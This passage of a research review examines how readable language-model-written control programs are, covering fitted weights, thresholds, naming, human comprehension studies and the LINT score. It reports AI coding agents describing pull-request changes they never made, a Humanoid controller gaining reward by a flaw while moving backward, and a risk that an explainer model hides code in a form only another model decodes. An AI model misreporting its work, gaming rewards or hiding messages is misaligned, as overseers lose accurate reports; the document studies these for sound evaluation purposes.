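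Every row and column of the matrix has a clear label, so a reader can tell that a certain weight sets how strongly the back-thigh motor responds to pitch. But the reader can't tell from the labels why that weight is 0.4 and not −0.2. One reason is that the features overlap. The angle of the back thigh enters both a sum over the back leg and a difference between the front and back legs, so changing one weight can cancel or double the effect of another. Another is that whatever a motor does changes the runner's posture, which changes most of the 14 features at the next step.

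Rescaling further obscures each weight's effect, because the program subtracts each feature's running average and divides by its running spread before applying the weight. In an invented example, the pitch feature is 0.46, its average is 0.10 and its spread is 0.20. The rescaled value is 1.8, so a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.72 to the torque. If the average were 0.30, the same posture and weight would contribute only 0.32. A reader therefore needs 14 averages and 14 spreads, along with the weights, to work out a single action.

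The resulting policy is in effect a one-layer neural network with named inputs. It is far smaller than the networks in earlier examples, and its weights give some information about the strategy. In HalfCheetah, the larger weights are mostly on features of the body's current state and the smaller ones on the clocks, so Ahmed and colleagues infer that the runner relies more on feedback than on a fixed rhythm. This is a fair description of how it runs, but someone who wanted it to lean forward a little less still wouldn't know which of the 84 numbers to change.

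Fitted weights also reflect any faults in the reward. The controller for Humanoid, another simulated walker, earned a return of 473 while typically finishing 0.44 meters behind its starting point, because the task rewards every time step without a fall. A reader could not tell this from the names of the controller's features.

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, describe a controller that uses jets to flatten the waves in a thin film of falling liquid. Its code contains both physical constants and fitted weights. The program measures the shape of the flow upstream of each jet, combines the measurements using weights such as −0.5847514, and waits 11 steps before acting. The wait roughly matches the time a wave takes to reach the jet, so a person could estimate it from the wave's speed and the distance to the jet. The weights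 have no such basis, and Garnier and colleagues warn against reading them as a model of the film's physics.

To move the controller from five jets to ten, the coding agent kept the same measurements and changed four constants. It changed the delay from 11 steps to 8, the overall gain from 0.3475 to 0.28, and the smoothing from 0.84 to 0.90. The fourth constant had made each jet respond 5% less than the one before, and the agent changed it so that each responds 3% more. All four changes are easy to read, but finding values that beat the best neural policy took about 500 episodes of search.

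Search can also set a constant to a value that makes its test meaningless. Bosio and colleagues print a program for catching a ball in a cup that moves the cup sideways if its distance from the ball is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test always succeeds. The test the model wrote was probably supposed to keep the cup still when the ball was close, but after tuning it has no effect, even though it is still in the code.

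Their program for a simulated four-legged robot has three sets of motor commands and uses the first set if a measure of uprightness is below 1.131. In that simulator, the measure is the cosine of the body's tilt, which cannot exceed 1, so the program always uses the first set and never uses the 24 numbers in the other two.

### Repairing thresholds from corrections

Roboticists had trouble setting thresholds long before language models began writing policy programs. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) describes work on soccer robots that switch between behaviors such as approaching the ball and kicking it. The switching conditions contain thresholds that have to suit the floor, the ball and the robot. People can often see that a robot should have kicked at a certain moment, but they find it much harder to say which threshold prevented it and how far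 off that threshold was. The researchers therefore asked people only to mark the moment in a log and name the right behavior, and used a solver to work out the numbers.

In the paper's example, the robot may kick only if the ball is less than maxDist away and its sideways offset is less than half of maxDist, which is set to 80. At the moment marked for correction, the ball was 50 units away with an offset of 40. The ball was close enough, but its offset was exactly half of maxDist, so the robot didn't kick. The solver plugs in the values recorded in the log, treats the thresholds as unknowns, and looks for the smallest total change to them that satisfies as many corrections as possible. Here it raises maxDist to 80.5 and leaves the other thresholds alone.

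The researchers compared this with a domain expert who had 30 minutes, all the code and a simulator.

| Behavior | Thresholds | Corrections | Success before | After expert tuning | After solver repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer attacker | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflecting a pass | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docking with a charger | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On a real robot, five corrections in two rounds raised the attacker's success from about a quarter to about 85%. Trying combinations of six thresholds in simulation reached the same 89% as the solver, but took 1,300 hours of processor time, compared with 10 milliseconds for the solver.

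The comparison with manual tuning is weaker than the table suggests, because it involved one expert and half an hour. The choice of corrections also matters, since some single corrections barely helped. As the same researchers stress in *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020), the method assumes that the program's rules are right and only its numbers are wrong. It would not have added a term for the ball's speed to the early Pong controller.

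*Robot Action Selection Learning via Layered Dimension Informed Program Synthesis* (2020) extended this work to generate the rules as well. Its procedure tracks physical units to exclude senseless operations such as adding a distance to a speed. A few corrections were again enough to repair the programs when they moved from simulation to real robots.

### What a person can set by reasoning

A person can set a constant by reasoning if it stands for something measurable and the code shows how the calculation uses it. One of Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari's network controllers estimates how many megabits per second each percent of capacity delivers. Its formula contains the number 11.8 and gives 12 for the best possible signal, but the true figure is 2.39. The program therefore reserved far too little capacity. The researchers replaced 11.8 with 2.19, which makes the formula give 2.39,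 and the controller's worst score over 16 simulated runs rose from 0.32 to 0.73. The search had returned the program with this mistake after making 64 proposals. The researchers also read four other controllers that scored below a handwritten rule and found a numerical error in each.

In another test, the researchers made the simulated cell deliver 10% less than the program assumed. The guaranteed service then missed its target 79.9% of the time, up from 2.4%. Multiplying the program's estimate by 0.9 brought this down to 2.2%, though ordinary traffic fared somewhat worse. But the researchers had created the fault themselves, and in the first case they knew the true figure from their simulator. A network operator would have to find the cause before making an equally simple edit.

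A reader can work out the effect of changing a threshold, but usually not the best value for it. The release rule in their main controller keeps a running average of signal quality, 30% from the newest reading and 70% from the previous average. It releases capacity when the average is below 6.5 and at least two of the last three readings are below 6. If the readings drop from 15 to 5 and stay there, the average after $k$ low readings is $5 + 10 \times 0.7^k$. That is 6.7 after five readings and 6.2 after six, so the program should release on the sixth, and in a test run it did. Raising the 6.5 threshold to 7 would move the release to the fifth. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the signal fades only briefly, which the code doesn't show. Choosing the value therefore takes trials, or a solver and a few marked mistakes, as in the work of Holtz and colleagues.

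The weights in a matrix like HalfCheetah's don't correspond to any outside quantity that a person could look up, and there is no simple way to predict how one weight will affect the run. A person can still choose the features and decide which behavior to reward, but has to let the search set the weights.

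## What names and comments tell the reader, and when they mislead

A threshold of −0.5 means little until a reader knows that the program compares it with `vy`, a vertical speed. The interface, the code that connects a program to its game or robot, may already provide names like this for what the agent observes and for the actions it can take. The language model makes up the other names, including those for variables and the phases of a task, and writes the comments and docstrings.

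### Names that come with the observation

OCAtari, an interface for Atari games, reads the console's memory and returns an object-based state with entries such as `Ball.y`. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) used it with INTERPRETER, their method for distilling neural policies into short Python programs. The first line below is a slightly simplified rule from their Pong program. The second is the same rule for an interface that supplies only a numbered list, with invented list positions.

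```
if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81: return "LEFT"
if s[1] - s[3] <= -0.81: return 3
```

The two lines have the same structure and the same effect. From the first, a reader can tell that the program compares the heights of the paddle and the ball. To learn this from the second, the reader has to look up `s[1]`, `s[3]` and action 3 outside the code. The distillation method didn't choose the names in the first line, so whoever built the interface deserves much of the credit for that line's readability. Descriptive names also make some mistakes easy to spot, such as a Pong program that uses `Enemy.y` when it should use `Ball.y`.

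Interface names can mislead too. The Pong paddle only moves up and down, but Atari's action names follow the joystick, so "LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up. The names also cover only what the interface includes. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the object list for the submarine game Seaquest omits the oxygen gauge, the agent can't base any decision on it. A reader who doesn't know the game would have no reason to notice that the gauge is missing.

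In LunarLander, the program receives eight unnamed numbers. The program GPT-4o wrote for Guo and colleagues assigns them to `x`, `y`, `vx`, `vy` and so on in its first line, and the rest of the code uses those names. Without that line, `vy < -1.0` would be `state[3] < -1.0`. If the model had swapped `vx` and `vy` in the first line, the program would still run without an error, but every rule about falling would test sideways speed.

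### Experiments with programmers

In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019) asked 72 professional C# developers to find errors in 15-line functions. Each developer saw some functions with full words as names (such as `request`), some with abbreviations (`rqs`) and some with arbitrary single letters. They found logic errors about 19% faster with full words than with abbreviations or letters, and abbreviations were no better than letters. The standardized effects of full words were 0.31 against letters and 0.34 against abbreviations, which is small to medium by the usual convention. Naming style made no clear difference in finding errors such as a missing semicolon, which people can spot without understanding the code.

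Accurate comments did not fully make up for poor names. A comment above each function explained what the variables stood for, but developers reading the single-letter versions kept going back to it. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed three times on the same function, so the results cover only people who found every error. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a similar experiment with 88 Java developers, who found logic errors about 14% faster when the names were longer and more specific.

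A misleading name can be worse than a meaningless one. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six real Java functions, hid the functions' own names, and asked what each function did. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while the others began with single letters and received the original names in two stages. The original names clearly helped with three of the functions. One of these finds the first of several search terms in a text. Developers who had the names from the start understood it in 2 to 7 minutes, while the others took 12.5 to 22.

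The original names of two other functions' parameters and variables misled some developers. One function replaces individual characters in a text and has parameters named `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Two of the four developers who saw these names from the start decided that it replaces one whole string with another. Everyone who first saw single letters instead of names got it right. The other function has a variable that holds a length, but its name suggests a string. Of the developers who saw this name from the start, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who started with letters was right. The groups were too small to estimate how often names mislead readers, but it probably happens because a plausible name gives them an explanation before they have checked the code.

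Developers in this study judged a function's parameters (its inputs) more useful than its internal variables in 79% of cases. Parameters probably help more when the question is what a function does. Still, a policy program's main input is the observation, so the names that matter most may be the ones the interface supplies.

Names seem to matter less when someone has to work out an exact result. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. They were right 40.5% of the time with the original variable names. Meaningless names lowered this by 1.8 percentage points and misleading names by 2.4, but with roughly 120 answers per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Answers took longer, by about a minute on top of an average of 140 seconds. The misleading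 names came at random from other software, such as `smoothArea` for a function that calculates a number sequence, so they were probably easier to recognize as wrong than `searchChars`.

### Descriptions written by language models

It is less clear how often language models choose misleading names. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026), models' code for tasks from real software projects scored higher for readability than the human version in 51% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. But code can score well for readability and still contain a false name. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), language models' ratings of code changed most when names were deliberately confusing, which suggests that the models rely on the meaning of the words. They might therefore give a good rating to code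 with plausible but false names.

There is more evidence about the descriptions that coding agents attach to pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests and found a strong mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among the partial and complete mismatches that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common type (45%) was a description of changes the agent had not made. Their automatic detector relies on rough signs, such as whether the change touches the file types the description mentions. It missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a hand-checked sample, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

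Other comparisons are more favorable to the agents. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents describe individual changes slightly better than people do (a similarity of 0.72 against 0.68) but summarize whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits. However, these measures compare overall content, so writing "left" instead of "right" in a comment would hardly affect them.

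The best material on policy programs comes from *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors and for Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote a program to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. The prompt can ask for self-explaining code, with detailed comments and a docstring that describes the intended strategy.

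Hennes and colleagues did not test whether such descriptions match how the programs play. They read the best programs themselves and explained how they work. In the experiment closest to such a test, they gave the model either its opponents' code or English summaries of that code. They scored the resulting rock-paper-scissors programs by their average result against 43 known opponents, minus their loss to the opponent that beat them by the most. When the model had a single attempt, its programs scored 63.5 with summaries and −54.3 with code, though the code runs varied enormously. When it could revise its program and saw only the five most important opponents, the scores were −44.3 with summaries and 122.1 with code. The summaries were evidently of some use, but they may have contained mistakes, and they were separate from the programs' docstrings.

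Two of the programs are published, so readers can check the code against the docstrings. According to its docstring, the rock-paper-scissors program combines votes from many predictors, weighting each by the fifth power of its score. The code does exactly that, so a predictor with twice the score of another gets 32 times the weight.

The poker program's docstring describes a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code contains no such parameter. The program counts how often the opponent folds, calls or raises in each situation, uses the counts to estimate the average profit of each action, and picks the most profitable. Someone who wanted a more cautious player would waste time looking for the bravery setting. The docstring probably dates from an earlier version. Under its prompt, the model had to edit the program in short search-and-replace blocks, which can easily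 leave old text in place.

Some of the poker program's minor names and comments are also misleading. The program sets a variable called `postflop_facing_bet` in seven places but never uses it. According to one comment, the variable records that the program is facing a bet, and according to another, that the opponent is. A third comment reads "P2 faces BB", meaning that the second player has to match the big blind, a compulsory opening bet. Under the rules in the prompt, the second player posts the big blind and the first player has to match it. The code follows those rules, so changing it to agree with the comment would introduce an error.

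### Clear names in a meaningless test

Even accurate names don't guarantee that a test makes sense. INTERPRETER's tests can subtract any input from any other, even if the two aren't comparable. One test in Kohler and colleagues' Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. They argue that tests with subtraction remain easy to understand because a difference can represent a distance, as `Player.y - Ball.y` does, but the difference in the Seaquest test doesn't.

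The same thing happens in their program for fertilizing maize in a simulated field. They distilled it from a human expert's rule, which applies 27 units of fertilizer after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. The program gives the same doses as the expert, and its first test is:

```
if nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50:
```

Subtracting days from nitrogen has no plain meaning, even though both names look clear. "Nitrogen" could refer to nitrogen in the soil, the plants or the fertilizer. The thresholds fit the schedule only if "nitrogen" means the total fertilizer applied so far.

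| Day | Fertilizer so far | Fertilizer minus days | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | −39 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | −40 | 27 |
| 44 | 27 | −17 | 0 |
| 45 | 27 | −18 | 35 |
| 79 | 62 | −17 | 0 |
| 80 | 62 | −18 | 54 |

The first dose depends on a second threshold, −39.5, which puts it on day 40 rather than day 39. The later doses both depend on −17.5. One threshold works for both only because the second dose happens to be 35 units and the third is due 35 days later, which brings the difference back to exactly −18. The printed program lacks one branch, and the table assumes that this branch applies no fertilizer.

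The coincidence makes the program hard to edit. If someone raised the second dose from 35 to 45, the total would be 72, and the difference would not reach −18 until day 90, so the third dose would come ten days late even though the edit had nothing to do with timing. A person would more likely write the rule as three dates and three doses, which anyone could change separately. A search that tracks physical units, like the one for soccer robots, would have rejected the test. The subtraction isn't meaningful, although an agricultural expert confirmed that the program's most important inputs fit agronomic principles.

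### Checking comments against actions

A reader can catch false comments by comparing the comment on each branch with the action the branch returns. It is best to work out what the action will do under the branch's condition before reading the comment, because a plausible description is hard to ignore. Software can do some of this checking. *CASCADE* (2026), for example, generates tests to find mismatches between code and documentation.

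In the lander program of Guo and colleagues, the actions are bare numbers that only the comments explain. Action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, and the comments name the engines correctly. But a reader also needs to know how each engine moves the craft. In LunarLander, action 3 pushes the craft to the right and turns it clockwise. The program correctly uses this action when the angle is positive, which means that the craft is leaning left.

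The program also returns 3 when the craft is to the right of the pad and moving further right. The comment describes this as correcting rightward drift, but the action pushes the craft further from the pad. It also turns the craft clockwise, so the main engine then pushes it to the right as well. The rules for small position adjustments near the ground have the same fault. The name "right engine" may have caused the mistake, since an engine on the right side of a craft would normally push it left. The full program usually lands successfully, so these rules may rarely apply, or the fault may exist only in the simplified, printed excerpt. Anyone with the full program could check by starting the craft to the right of the pad with some rightward speed.

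## Whether readers can tell what a program will do

In *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis asked 93 people to match short programs to videos of the programs running.

The researchers recruited volunteers through the mailing lists of two computing departments in different countries. Sixty volunteers from one department worked on MicroRTS, a simplified two-player strategy game in which workers gather resources and construct buildings, and soldiers fight. Another 33 from the other department worked on Karel the Robot, a grid world originally made for teaching programming. The MicroRTS group rated its programming experience at 1.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), while the Karel group averaged 2.7. Differences in results between the games may therefore be due to differences between the groups.

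Participants read a tutorial on the game and its programming language, then answered review questions. The MicroRTS group also got a worked example, because its language is unusual. Participants saw the programs in random order and rated how interpretable each one was, from 1 to 5, before choosing the video that best matched its behavior.

| Game | Program | Lines | Average rating | Correct video |
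|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karel | StairClimber | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Karel | Maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Karel | FourCorners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Karel | Seeder | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |
| Karel | TopOff | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |
| MicroRTS | Program 1 | 11 | 3.90 | 56% |
| MicroRTS | Program 2 | 11 | 3.90 | 59% |
| MicroRTS | Program 1 with useless code added | 23 | 3.40 | 49% |
| MicroRTS | Program 2 with useless code added | 23 | 3.19 | 40% |

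Bashir and colleagues don't report how many videos each question offered, so the success rate for pure guessing is unknown. It would be 25% with four videos and 33% with three, and in either case the answers for TopOff were no better than guesses. The percentages are consistent with 32 respondents in Karel, which gives TopOff a 95% interval from about 15% to 48%. Guessing between two videos would succeed 50% of the time, so it is unlikely that there were only two, unless the program was actively misleading. The paper labels its own, narrower intervals 95%, but they have the width of 90% intervals.

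The useless code lowered the ratings of both MicroRTS programs by more than chance would explain. It probably also reduced correct answers, which fell from 57% to 44% across the two programs. That fall was not significant for either program alone, probably because the study was too small.

### Why the ratings and the answers disagree

Participants rated Seeder the least interpretable of the Karel programs, yet two thirds of them picked the correct video for it. They rated TopOff more interpretable, but it got less than half as many correct answers. Some participants said they could easily rule out certain videos for Seeder. The share of correct answers therefore depends partly on how plausible the wrong videos were, and a reader who understood only part of a program could still answer correctly.

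TopOff has a different problem, which is visible in the code. Its task is to walk along the bottom row of the grid and put a second marker wherever there already is one. In a simplified notation, the program is:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if marker_here:
        while right_is_clear:
            move
            move
        put_marker
        while not left_is_clear:
            turn_left
            move
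            turn_left
            move
            turn_right
    move
```

As the robot walks along the bottom row, it has a wall on its right and open floor on its left. Neither inner loop starts, at least until the robot gets to the far end, so nine of the 14 lines do nothing and the robot just walks and adds markers. To see this, a reader has to consider both the code and the position of the wall. Someone who assumes that every line matters will probably look for a video in which the robot leaves the row.

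The FourCorners program, which should put a marker in each corner, seems to rely on a rule that isn't in the code. The printed program works if the robot turns around whenever it hits a wall, but it could never mark a corner if the robot stayed put instead. A reader who doesn't know this rule can't predict what the program will do from the code alone.

MicroRTS programs raise similar difficulties. They loop over the player's units and give each one an order, which later lines can't change. The first program in the study sends two workers to harvest and gives everyone else the order `idle`. Later lines contain orders to attack the closest enemy and build a barracks. According to the language's description, an idle unit stays where it is and attacks only if an enemy comes within range. If all the remaining units take that order, none are left to attack or build. But if the order applies only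 while an enemy is in range, units with no enemy nearby can still take the later orders. The language's grammar has a command called `attackIfInRange` where the description has `idle`, which suggests the second reading, but a participant who took "idle" literally would have looked for quite a different video.

All of these programs came from search procedures working in small domain-specific languages, not from a language model writing Python. Karel's language has five actions and five sensor tests. It has no variables, no thresholds apart from loop counts, and no comments, so the writer's choice of names could not help or mislead readers. A language model's Python would probably be easier to follow line by line. It would also be longer, since even the 59-line lander is four times the length of TopOff, and it would often contain magic constants and a memory of earlier steps. The percentages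 in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how well people would do with such programs, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

Part of the result probably carries over. Readers made mistakes on programs of 11 to 14 lines, in languages they had just learned, and in several cases they lacked information about the world or the simulator rather than the code. Readers of longer programs with better names would lack that information too.

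### Trees, programs and prose

Simulatability requires readers to work out the next action, which is harder than recognizing a video of a whole run. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing this in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. They recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway.

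Participants first watched the car drive for a minute. They then saw four eight-second clips. After each clip, they predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options including "none of the above", and rated their confidence. They then repeated the tasks with a description of the car's policy to consult. Each participant got either a decision tree diagram, the same logic written as if-else statements, a prose description, or a version of the prose with indentation and simpler wording.

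People with the tree predicted about 1.3 more of the four clips correctly than people with the tidied prose, and about 1.1 more than people with the original prose. Tambwekar and colleagues also calculated a score for how much the description had helped each person:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}.$$

Here $\delta$ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the person's confidence (from 0.2 to 1), and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the rounds without and with the description. Someone who changes one fully confident wrong answer to a fully confident correct one gains 2 points. The tree scored 2.5 points higher than the tidied prose, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the tidied prose.

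The program helped people predict what it would do, though apparently less than a diagram of the same rules did. Readers can see at a glance which branches of a tree exclude each other, but with nested if-statements they have to keep track of the indentation. Drawing the branches as a diagram might be an easy way to help readers of a short policy program without loops or memory. The trees in this experiment had at most four levels, and a diagram of a much larger program could be as hard to follow as the code.

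Tambwekar and colleagues write that people with little computer science experience predicted better with the tidied prose than with the tree or the program. Their figures fit a slightly weaker claim, that these people did about equally well with all three. The adjustment for little experience is 2.2 points against the tree and 1.4 against the program. If it works like an ordinary interaction term in a regression, it roughly cancels the advantages above without reversing them. On either reading, seeing the actual rules mainly helped people with more computer science experience.

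Participants rated the tidied prose as more useful than the tree or the program, but they predicted the car's behavior less well from prose. They rated the program as the hardest of the four formats to use, and one person who got it called it "functionally useless" for the task. This mismatch between ratings and predictions matters for programs written by language models, because they come with fluent docstrings and summaries that readers may well prefer to the code.

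Another reason to distrust ratings is that the opening video affected them. The same policy drove the car in both versions of the video, but some participants saw it crash and others saw it reach the finish line. Those who saw it finish scored 12 points higher on attitude to the description they got afterwards. The version they saw made no difference to how well they predicted what the car would do.

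Silva, Gombolay and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning*, had people work with a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. The network was the hardest to interpret, as most people would expect. This supports the claim that a small tree is more readable than a network, but it doesn't show whether a particular 150-line program is readable enough to correct.

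Kohler and colleagues asked only for opinions when they evaluated their distillation method, INTERPRETER. They showed 19 machine-learning practitioners Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. For each policy, the practitioners judged how well they could detect which inputs matter, how each element contributes to the choice of action, and whether the agent acts for the right reasons. The practitioners rated INTERPRETER highest on all three. The runner-up was NUDGE, which writes its policies as logical rules.

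Participants in this study did not have to predict an action or find a fault. Pong agents are known to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and one of the six tests in INTERPRETER's simple Pong program refers to the opponent, so the researchers could easily have asked the practitioners to find that test. The ratings show only that people who work with such models felt more comfortable with short if-statements than with the alternatives. One Pong policy per method is also little evidence, and Kohler and colleagues call the study limited and want a more diverse group of users.

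### Letting a language model stand in for the reader

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate. Bashir and colleagues proposed one called LINT, short for "LLM-based interpretability", before they ran their study with people. It is based on the idea that someone who reads an interpretable program can describe its behavior in ordinary words, and someone else can rebuild the program from that description.

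GPT-4 both explains the program and reconstructs it. One copy, the explainer, gets the program and a description of its language, and writes an account of what the agent does. The account may not use programming jargon or give line-by-line instructions. A second copy checks that the account follows these rules, and if it doesn't, the explainer has to write another. This check is meant to stop the explainer from just restating the code. Without it, even a neural network could get a perfect score, because the explainer could list its weights. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the account and the description of the language, and writes a new program.

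The last step compares how the two programs behave. Let $\pi$ be the original, $\pi'$ the reconstruction, and $S$ the set of states that the original encounters when it plays. The main measure is the share of these states in which both programs choose the same action:

$$B(\pi, \pi') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[\pi(s) = \pi'(s)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A second measure is the difference in total reward. The whole procedure runs several times, and the LINT score is the average.

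According to one explanation of the Maze program, Karel turns right whenever the way to the right is clear, and otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, then moves. The reconstructor wrote nine lines instead of the original seven and arranged the conditions differently, but the robot behaved in exactly the same way, so the run scored 1.0. Other runs scored lower, and the average for Maze was 0.63. The first version of LINT kept only the best of five attempts, which would have given this program a perfect score. Averaging is stricter and probably closer to what matters in practice, since a reader usually tries to understand a program only once.

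Bashir and colleagues first tested LINT by adding useless code to programs, a standard technique for making software hard to read. In MicroRTS, for example, they added a block that orders every unit except workers to harvest, which has no effect because only workers can harvest. The average score of 20 MicroRTS programs fell from 0.72 to 0.65 with a little useless code and to 0.58 with more. For the five Karel programs, it fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and then to 0.09. The programs' behavior hadn't changed, so the drop must come from the difficulty of describing and rebuilding them. In the earlier paper, the score also fell for policies that people had written in Java, which are closer to ordinary code.

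In *LINT*, a master's thesis on the score, Bashir (2024) writes that people who fully understand a program can accurately anticipate its behavior. By that standard, the test with useless code is only indirect, since the reader is still GPT-4. The study with 93 people made it possible to compare the score with human readers. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It also includes a simpler method in which GPT-4 rated the programs' interpretability directly, from 0 to 1.

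| Score | Karel: ratings | Karel: correct videos | MicroRTS: ratings | MicroRTS: correct videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINT | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Direct rating by GPT-4 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

The direct ratings were a poor guide to how well people understood the programs. GPT-4 gave its highest MicroRTS rating, 0.75, to the second program with useless code added, for which people picked the right video least often. Asking a model whether code is clear seems much less informative than giving it a task that requires understanding the code. The studies with people suggest the same about asking humans.

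LINT's correlations with correct answers are low, at 0.20 in Karel and 0.13 in MicroRTS, but they understate how well it did. Reproducing them from the published averages shows that they compare the score with each person's individual answers. LINT gives each program a single score, so it can't explain why one participant got TopOff right and another got it wrong. Even a score that ranked and spaced the programs perfectly would have reached only 0.31 in Karel and 0.15 in MicroRTS, which makes LINT's results respectable.

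The correlations are still thin evidence, because they are based on only five programs in one game and four in the other. Hundreds of answers make them statistically significant, but with so few programs, a handful of lucky placements would be enough to produce them. The score was also badly wrong for individual programs. FourCorners scored 0.01 and Seeder 0.02, which would mean that they are practically impossible to understand, yet more than half of the participants chose the right video for each.

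### Counting lines instead

Bashir and colleagues also considered counts of lines, loops and conditions, and concluded that none of them reliably measures interpretability. Their argument depends on a set of C programs that includes winners of a contest for unreadable code, which have 4 to 9 lines, and clear versions of the same programs, which have 11 to 18. The researchers treated the shorter versions as harder to understand, but did not test readers on any of the C programs. They assumed an interpretability of 0 for the contest winners and 1 for the clear versions.

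In the two games where people answered questions, they did worse on longer programs, and line count predicted their answers about as well as LINT, which runs three copies of a language model. Line count's correlation with correct answers, calculated the same way as LINT's, is −0.25 in Karel and −0.13 in MicroRTS. The two measures may be this close only for programs that are in the same small language and haven't been deliberately compressed. LINT would be more useful for comparing programs of similar length or for catching short but cryptic code.

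The contest programs do show that line counts are easy to game. A coding agent told to keep its code short could pack several steps into one expression, which would improve the count but make the code worse. Cyclomatic complexity has a similar weakness, as the Pong program with its 37 routes shows. Software engineers have looked for a better measure for years, but *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2021) compared existing metrics with developers' actual understanding and found none that worked. The readability scores that some studies report for code written by language models are therefore weak evidence that people understand it.

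### What a high LINT score can hide

One of the published reconstructions shows how a program can get a perfect score from an explanation that would mislead a person. The original ten-line MicroRTS program sends up to 25 workers to harvest, but the explanation reads as if the limit were 25 units of resources. The explanation also says that the player sets up "a forward base closer to the enemy territory", when the program only places a barracks next to a worker, on the side facing the enemy. The reconstructor still wrote a program that behaved identically, because it needed only the names and numbers from the text, and the language has only one harvest command where the 25 could go.

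The reconstruction also gave worker training a lower priority than the original did. This makes no difference in the early game, because the player still lacks the resources for the alternatives or can't use them yet. LINT compares programs only in states that the original encounters, so it would miss a misunderstanding that matters only in rarer situations. Those include the situations where people most want to find failures by reading the code, such as when the Breakout controller has gone a thousand steps without a point.

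The score also depends on the model. In a test with ten classic programming problems, such as calculating factorials and listing prime numbers, GPT-4 rebuilt every clear program and none of the contest winners. But a model that reads "the first 100 prime numbers" can write the program from memory, whatever the original looked like. Models much stronger than GPT-4 would probably also rebuild more of the Karel programs, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for people to understand. LINT scores from different years are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model.

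Bashir and colleagues warn against using LINT as a target when searching for programs, because the explainer could learn to pass the code along in a form that only the reconstructor can decode. They recommend it as a low-effort check during research, which seems about right given the score's record. People could use it to sort a large batch of programs and then read a few of them.

### Running time and file size

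The simplest substitutes for readers are running time and file size, which require no language model. Kohler and colleagues used both as proxies for simulatability in their 2025 comparison of policy types.

Running time can be a misleading measure of how hard a policy is to follow. In the INTERPRETER paper, Kohler and colleagues timed policies with 64 tests. The Python programs took an average of 79 microseconds per action, decision trees run by scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, took 236, and neural networks took 466. The programs are direct translations of such trees, so the threefold difference between the two comes from the software around the rules, not from how hard the rules are to follow. The 2025 comparison avoids this problem because all of its policies are in the same plain Python.

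With that correction, the proxies work for broad comparisons. Kohler and colleagues report that the proxies lead to similar conclusions to user studies, in which small trees do better than networks. Measuring running time also reveals some programs that look simpler than they are, such as the planner for the four-legged robot, which has few branches but does a long calculation at every step.

Choosing between two programs that are each a page or two of if-statements is harder, and here the proxies don't measure most of what affected readers in the experiments. The two idle loops in TopOff take almost no time to run, because the computer checks one condition for each and moves on, but a person has to work out that the conditions are always false. A test that subtracts days from nitrogen runs as fast as one that compares two heights. Replacing `s[1] - s[3]` with `Player.y - Ball.y` doesn't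 change the calculation, but it makes the file larger, so ranking by file size would put the version with names as less readable.

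## What happened when people edited the code by hand

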